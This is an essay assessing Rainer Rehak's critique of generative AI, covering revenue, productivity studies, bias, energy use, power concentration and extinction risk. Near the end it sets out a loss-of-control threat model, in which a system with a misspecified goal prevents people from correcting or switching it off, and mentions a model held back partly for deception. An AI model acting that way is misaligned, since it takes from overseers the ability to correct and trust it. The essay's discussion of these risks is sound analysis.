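Rehak supports his claim that no viable business model exists by quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said in 2019 that the company had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might do so. Rehak comments that apparently little has changed in the seven years since.

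This was wrong when he wrote it, and the figures are now much larger. Todd reports that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annualised revenue of $100 billion, a projection from recent income of more than $8 billion a month. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic alone had reached about $65 billion by September.

The more serious part of Rehak's objection is about whether the companies can cover their costs. A company can have high revenue and still lose money because of what it spends on computing power and new models. Rehak cites a loss at OpenAI of at least 10 billion euros in one quarter of 2025, a figure The Register inferred from the accounts of Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Investors evidently expect profits, since Anthropic has had what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster" stock market launch, but they may be wrong.

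Rehak named the chipmaker Nvidia as the only clear winner. It certainly is a winner, with a net income of $65.3 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Much of what Nvidia earns is a cost to the companies that offer AI. By late 2026, customers were clearly willing to pay for generative AI, but its long-term profitability was still uncertain.

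### Do programmers work faster?

Rehak's strongest evidence on productivity is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks with AI actually took 19% longer.

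The trial justifies Rehak's warning that users' own impressions are poor evidence. It doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, because it covered a small group who knew their own code unusually well and used AI tools from the first half of 2025.

Rehak does not mention an important qualification that METR published nine days before his hearing in March 2026. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes problems with a second, larger experiment. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure working time when people ran several AI agents at once. The researchers concluded that their data were unreliable and probably underestimated the time that AI saved.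 However, the developers' reluctance does not prove that AI helped them, since participants in the first trial also felt faster than they were.

METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a month before Rehak's hearing, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and nobody worked without AI, but it suggests that results from early 2025 quickly become a poor guide to current tools.

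Evidence from ordinary companies is more useful for judging Rehak's claim. The economists Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Because the firms introduced AI at different times, the economists could compare changes in firms that had just adopted it with changes in firms that had not yet done so. Both AI assistants and AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output did not increase as much. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code, commented more and sent a larger share of it back for revision.

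This study contradicts Rehak's claim that developers benefit little or not at all from AI assistants, but it supports his other concern, that machine-made work needs additional checking. Rehak also writes vaguely that experts expect "further progress" in programming. His source was stronger than he suggests. It was an article by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic about a group of AI agents that had already written a working compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer.

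### The wider economy

Rehak's claim of minimal economic effects has held up best for whole economies. He cites *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, for which Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

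The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, while reducing employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain, just under half a percentage point a year, would be far from Wildberger's historic rupture, though noticeable in countries where productivity grows by only about 1% a year. The survey asked about AI in general, so it is weaker evidence about generative AI than Rehak suggests, and in relying on it he uses "AI" in the broad sense that he criticises in others.

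In the same passage, Rehak also misdescribes Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He cites it for what "real economic results" show, but the paper contains a forecast. Acemoglu estimated which tasks AI could take over and how much it would save on each, then calculated a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate depends on how capable the systems become, so it is not independent evidence that their effect will stay small.

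The figures so far support Rehak. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. The companies' revenue is compatible with this, because $100 billion a year is a huge sum for two firms but very small compared with the world economy. Customers' payments also show only that they expect a benefit.

Rehak suggests that the unreliability of language models may explain their small economic effect. That is plausible where people have to check every answer, but there are other explanations. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that German firms were still experimenting with ChatGPT more than using it strategically. It attributed this to a poor fit between an American product and German rules, routines and business models. It also saw an opportunity for European companies to offer something more suitable. Chen and Stratton's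 results suggest that code review is a bottleneck, since faster coding helps a firm little if the same number of people must review more code.

Earlier technologies also took time to affect growth. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not clearly increase until the mid-1990s. Generative AI may not follow the same course, but weak growth in the first years after ChatGPT could mean either that the technology has little to offer or that firms have not yet learned to use it.

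## Present harms, concentrated power and the dispute over extinction risk

Rehak thinks the public debate about AI should address how organisations already use it. In the 2025 paper, Rehak lists ten consequences and dangers: changes in the labour market, exploitative data supply chains, the growing power of a few companies, personalised surveillance, AI-generated spam and fraud, commercial appropriation of online culture, a neo-colonial distribution of computing infrastructure, military uses, rising energy consumption, and careless use of AI in sensitive areas such as welfare, lending and hiring.

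He gives most of these only a phrase and a reference. *Mythos der Maschine?* (Heiland, Schütt et al., 2024), an editorial in the left-wing journal PROKLA, adds some detail on supply chains. Companies pay people, many of them in the global South, to label training data, step in when a system fails and check its results. These workers can spend hours sorting possibly pornographic material, under pressure and for little money.

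### Harmful advice: the case of Tessa

In the 2026 statement, Rehak writes that in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, dismissed four employees who had founded a union and replaced them on its helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. Tessa gave harmful advice to especially vulnerable people. Rehak includes the case among errors he attributes to the statistical architecture of language models.

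The history is more complicated, as Kate Wells reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023). Tessa existed before the labour dispute. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues had designed it as a prevention programme with prewritten replies, and a trial with 700 women had found that it reduced worries about weight and body shape. In May 2023 an activist, Sharon Maxwell, reported that Tessa had advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and to weigh herself regularly. NEDA then took it offline. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added a generative AI question-and-answer function. NEDA said it had not approved the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it.

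Tessa was therefore only partly generative, and the part researchers had tested was not generative. These details support Rehak's argument better than his own version of the case does. The chatbot gave ordinary dieting advice, common on the internet, which was dangerous because of who was asking for it. As in the Air Canada case, organisations made the important decisions. Cass changed a medical product, and NEDA offered it to patients without noticing the change.

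Rehak also cites a 2024 study by Rainer Mühlhoff and Marte Henningsen of a tool for grading homework, which schools in Rhineland-Palatinate could use. The marks often depended on chance. Revising a text as the tool had suggested did not improve its mark, and only texts written by ChatGPT received the top mark. A pupil can hardly contest such a mark, because the teacher cannot explain it either.

### Discrimination in lending, policing and salary advice

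Rehak's main example of discrimination is a system that grants loans based on income. He argues that an accurate system would reproduce the gender pay gap, and that making it fair would make it mathematically incorrect.

Suppose a bank lends only to people who earn at least 2,500 euros a month, and 60 of 100 male applicants but only 45 of 100 female applicants earn that much. If the bank applies the limit to everyone, women receive fewer loans. To approve as many women as men, it would have to lend to 15 women whose income it considers too low.

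The choice is this stark only if fairness means equal approval rates. Someone who thinks that people with equal incomes should be treated equally would call the first system fair. Income also predicts only roughly whether a person will repay, and data on past payments might both make the system more accurate and reduce the gap. But where the groups actually differ in how often they repay, some definitions of fairness conflict. Rehak rightly concludes that people have to negotiate which definition should apply before anyone builds the system.

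His second example is predictive policing, the use of software to predict where crime will occur. Rehak writes that in some cases fewer than one percent of the predictions were accurate. This fits the findings of an investigation by Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu for The Markup, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). They checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime.

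Burglaries are rare on any given block on any given day, so even a good forecast would usually be wrong. A better test is whether the software outperforms the police working without it. George Mohler and colleagues found in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) that an algorithm adapted from earthquake research predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. Some of them had founded PredPol and so had an interest in this result. Still, the result contradicts Rehak's claim that calculations from social data give a true prediction only if the future is exactly like the past. Insurers' ability to set premiums also contradicts it.

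His objection about racism is stronger, because police find more offences where they patrol more, and software that learns from their records will send them back to the same neighbourhoods. Rehak also points out that if the developers had included the financial damage from past crimes, the software would mainly have sent officers to business and financial districts.

Both examples are arguments about automated decisions in general and don't involve a language model, so they don't show whether ChatGPT discriminates. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Aleksandra Sorokovikova, Pavel Chizhov and colleagues tested language models for bias. The models' scores on knowledge questions hardly changed when they were told to answer as a person of a certain sex or origin, but their advice on salary negotiations differed widely. In one example, OpenAI's model o3 advised a male medical specialist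 to ask for $400,000 a year and a woman with the same qualifications to ask for $280,000.

A model that predicts what employers pay women might be accurate in giving a lower figure than it gives for men. The same figure is bad advice, because it helps preserve the pay gap. Rehak's dilemma between accuracy and fairness therefore depends on what a system is for, which supports his view that the purpose should be settled first. This kind of discrimination is also harder to detect than discrimination by a bank, because each user sees only one answer.

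### Surveillance

Surveillance appears in both the 2023 and the 2025 list, without an explanation. Rehak comes closest to explaining it in an example about schools. Software that adapts lessons to each pupil may serve a goal that everyone shares, but it processes extensive data on the children's behaviour, progress and social connections. He uses the example to show that people can agree on a goal and still disagree about the means.

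Heiland and colleagues are more specific about the workplace, where employers use algorithms to monitor staff and plan shifts. German trade unions are particularly worried about personality profiles and the automated analysis of employees' emotions. Much of this software is older than ChatGPT. Language models could extend it to conversations and emails, which until now a person had to read, but Rehak does not discuss this.

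### The "nuclear power of the digital world"

Rehak says much more about the companies' power. Advocates of "democratising" AI expect it to become cheap enough for everyone to use. Rehak replies that this means access for businesses, while democratic control would let communities help design the systems. He thinks such control is possible for small, specialised programs but illusory for large language models. Their developers have to collect and check data from all over the world, train the model, pay people to refine it, and then repeat the process as data and systems age.

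Rehak calls such AI the nuclear power of the digital world because only powerful organisations can build and run it, and they rent out access while keeping control. A company that builds its customer service on a rented model must accept it if the owner raises the price, changes the model's behaviour or withdraws the model. Rehak also quotes an early OpenAI email, according to which "it's totally OK to not share the science" once the company gets closer to building AI.

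The market for computing power supports Rehak's argument about concentrated power. Heiland and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65% of the cloud market, on which almost every other developer depends. They expect generative AI to strengthen these companies further, because access to data centres now matters more than good training data.

Open-weight models are the main evidence against the comparison. Anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware, so the developer cannot change the price, read users' requests or switch the model off. They are also no longer far behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind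 the best closed models available to the public. A hospital or ministry that does not want to send its data to an American company can therefore run a strong model itself.

Rehak considered this objection in 2023, when he wrote that small models for self-hosting change nothing because users still lack the other ingredients for making one, and he kept the argument in 2025. A user who downloads Kimi gets neither the training data nor the computing power, and depends on Moonshot for the next version. But this argument is about who can build a model, while his claim about rented access is about who can use one. Open weights have largely solved the problem of rented access for organisations that can afford the hardware. They have done little to reduce the concentration of development, and they have added a dependence on a few Chinese companies.

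### Energy and water

To support his call for absolute caps on consumption, Rehak writes that data centres use about a quarter of Frankfurt's electricity. He also writes that producing a 100-word email with ChatGPT, including a few rounds of correction, uses about 140 watt-hours.

The figure of 140 watt-hours for an email is far too high for current systems. In *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text request to Gemini. At that rate, 140 watt-hours would power more than 580 requests, and an email with ten rounds of correction would need about 2.6 watt-hours. Google was measuring its own product and left out the energy used to train the model. Long tasks for reasoning models also need much more energy than the median request. But these limitations are unlikely to explain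 most of the difference for a short email.

A tiny amount per request can still add up to a large total, so the case for caps does not depend on this number. A more serious objection is that the EU already limits the total emissions of its power stations through emissions trading. A separate cap for AI would therefore do less for the climate than Rehak suggests, though it could still protect local grids and water supplies.

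### Neither rescue nor extinction

In September 2026 the German media were discussing the much larger danger of human extinction. After an employee left Anthropic, Stoppel (2026), in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* ("How Could a Super-AI Wipe Out Humanity?"), reported for the news site n-tv that some insiders saw a real risk of this within a few years. Two days later, the Rhein-Zeitung ran a syndicated report, *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* (2026), on whether AI would wipe out humanity or whether doomsday scenarios were distracting people from the real dangers.

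In 2023, Rehak expected neither that a good AI would rescue humanity nor that an "uncontrollable, therefore evil superintelligence" would wipe it out. He argued that nothing indicates anyone can build AGI on current computers, and that people keep talking about it because of science fiction films and because companies profit from it. He added that stories of "human versus machine" hide the questions of who owns the systems and what the owners use them for. As evidence of a business motive, he cited a newspaper report that Elon Musk founded an AI company in 2023, shortly after signing an open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

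The best-known statement of the opposite view is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, but also Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The statement contains no argument, so it shows only that many experts took the risk seriously.

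Bengio later chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which more than 100 experts reviewed the evidence. The report discusses "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. People who fear this argue that developers who train a system to pursue goals over many steps cannot specify exactly what they want, so the system may learn a somewhat different goal. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and is not switched off, so one that plans and hacks better than people do might prevent them from correcting it.

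None of these steps requires consciousness or malice. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine built to make as many paper clips as possible uses up everything people need to live. Rehak's phrase "uncontrollable, therefore evil" misses the argument, since a system can be uncontrollable because its developers made a mistake.

The experts did not present this as a forecast. In February 2026 they saw early signs of the relevant abilities in existing systems, but not enough for such a scenario, and reported that specialists disagree widely about how likely it is. Systems have since become considerably more capable, and by September OpenAI was holding back a model partly because of deception.

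### Which of Rehak's arguments concern the risk itself

Only some of Rehak's arguments could show that the extinction risk is small. The most important is that AGI is out of reach, but he defines AGI as conscious and emotional. For the lack of reliable evidence, he cites a *Nature* news article about a dispute over a theory of consciousness. A lack of consciousness would not limit how well a computer can plan or break into other computers. His claim that AI systems have no intentions of their own has the same weakness, because the argument for extinction risk requires only a system that reliably works towards a result.

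Doubts about what the technology can do are more relevant. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan well. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S." If he is right, the danger is at least further away. But tests can refute his claim about what language models can do. Rehak's evidence of unreliability came mostly from models of 2023 to 2025.

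His remarks about business motives and science fiction concern the people who talk about the risk. They give a reason to distrust warnings from someone who sells the product, and many Germans evidently do. Stoppel (2026), in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* ("Why Are AI Companies, of All People, Warning of the Apocalypse?"), reported that critics suspected the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of "doom trolling", or describing apocalyptic scenarios for reasons that had little to do with real concern. Heiland and colleagues had similarly called the apocalypse a "sales pitch" that attracts capital and attention. They quote Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He said this in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, which makes it a weak example of a sales pitch.

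The motive behind a warning does not determine whether it is true. Companies could exaggerate a real danger, and some people who warn of it have no AI product to sell. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) ("It Is Time to Get Rid of the CEO"), the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, demanded that companies prove their systems safe and beneficial on the way to AGI. He admitted that it is difficult to define "safe" for AI. His demand also answers Rehak's complaint that such warnings hide the responsible organisations, because it places the burden of proof on the companies.

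### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The remaining claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from everything on Rehak's list. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than catastrophic risks, whichever headlines they had read.

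The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one danger at a time. They are weaker evidence about parliaments, newspapers and research funders, which have limited time and money. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of coverage. Rehak is mainly concerned with political debate, which the experiments did not measure.

The European Union offers a rough test of whether warnings about extinction distract lawmakers from present harms. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the *Statement on AI Risk* almost word for word in September 2023. Three months later, negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which sets strict requirements for systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, two of the areas Rehak lists. The law has large gaps, and Heiland and colleagues criticise its exemption for the military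 and national security and its exceptions for facial recognition by the police. Governments wanted to use the technology themselves, which explains those exceptions more simply than fear of a superintelligence does.
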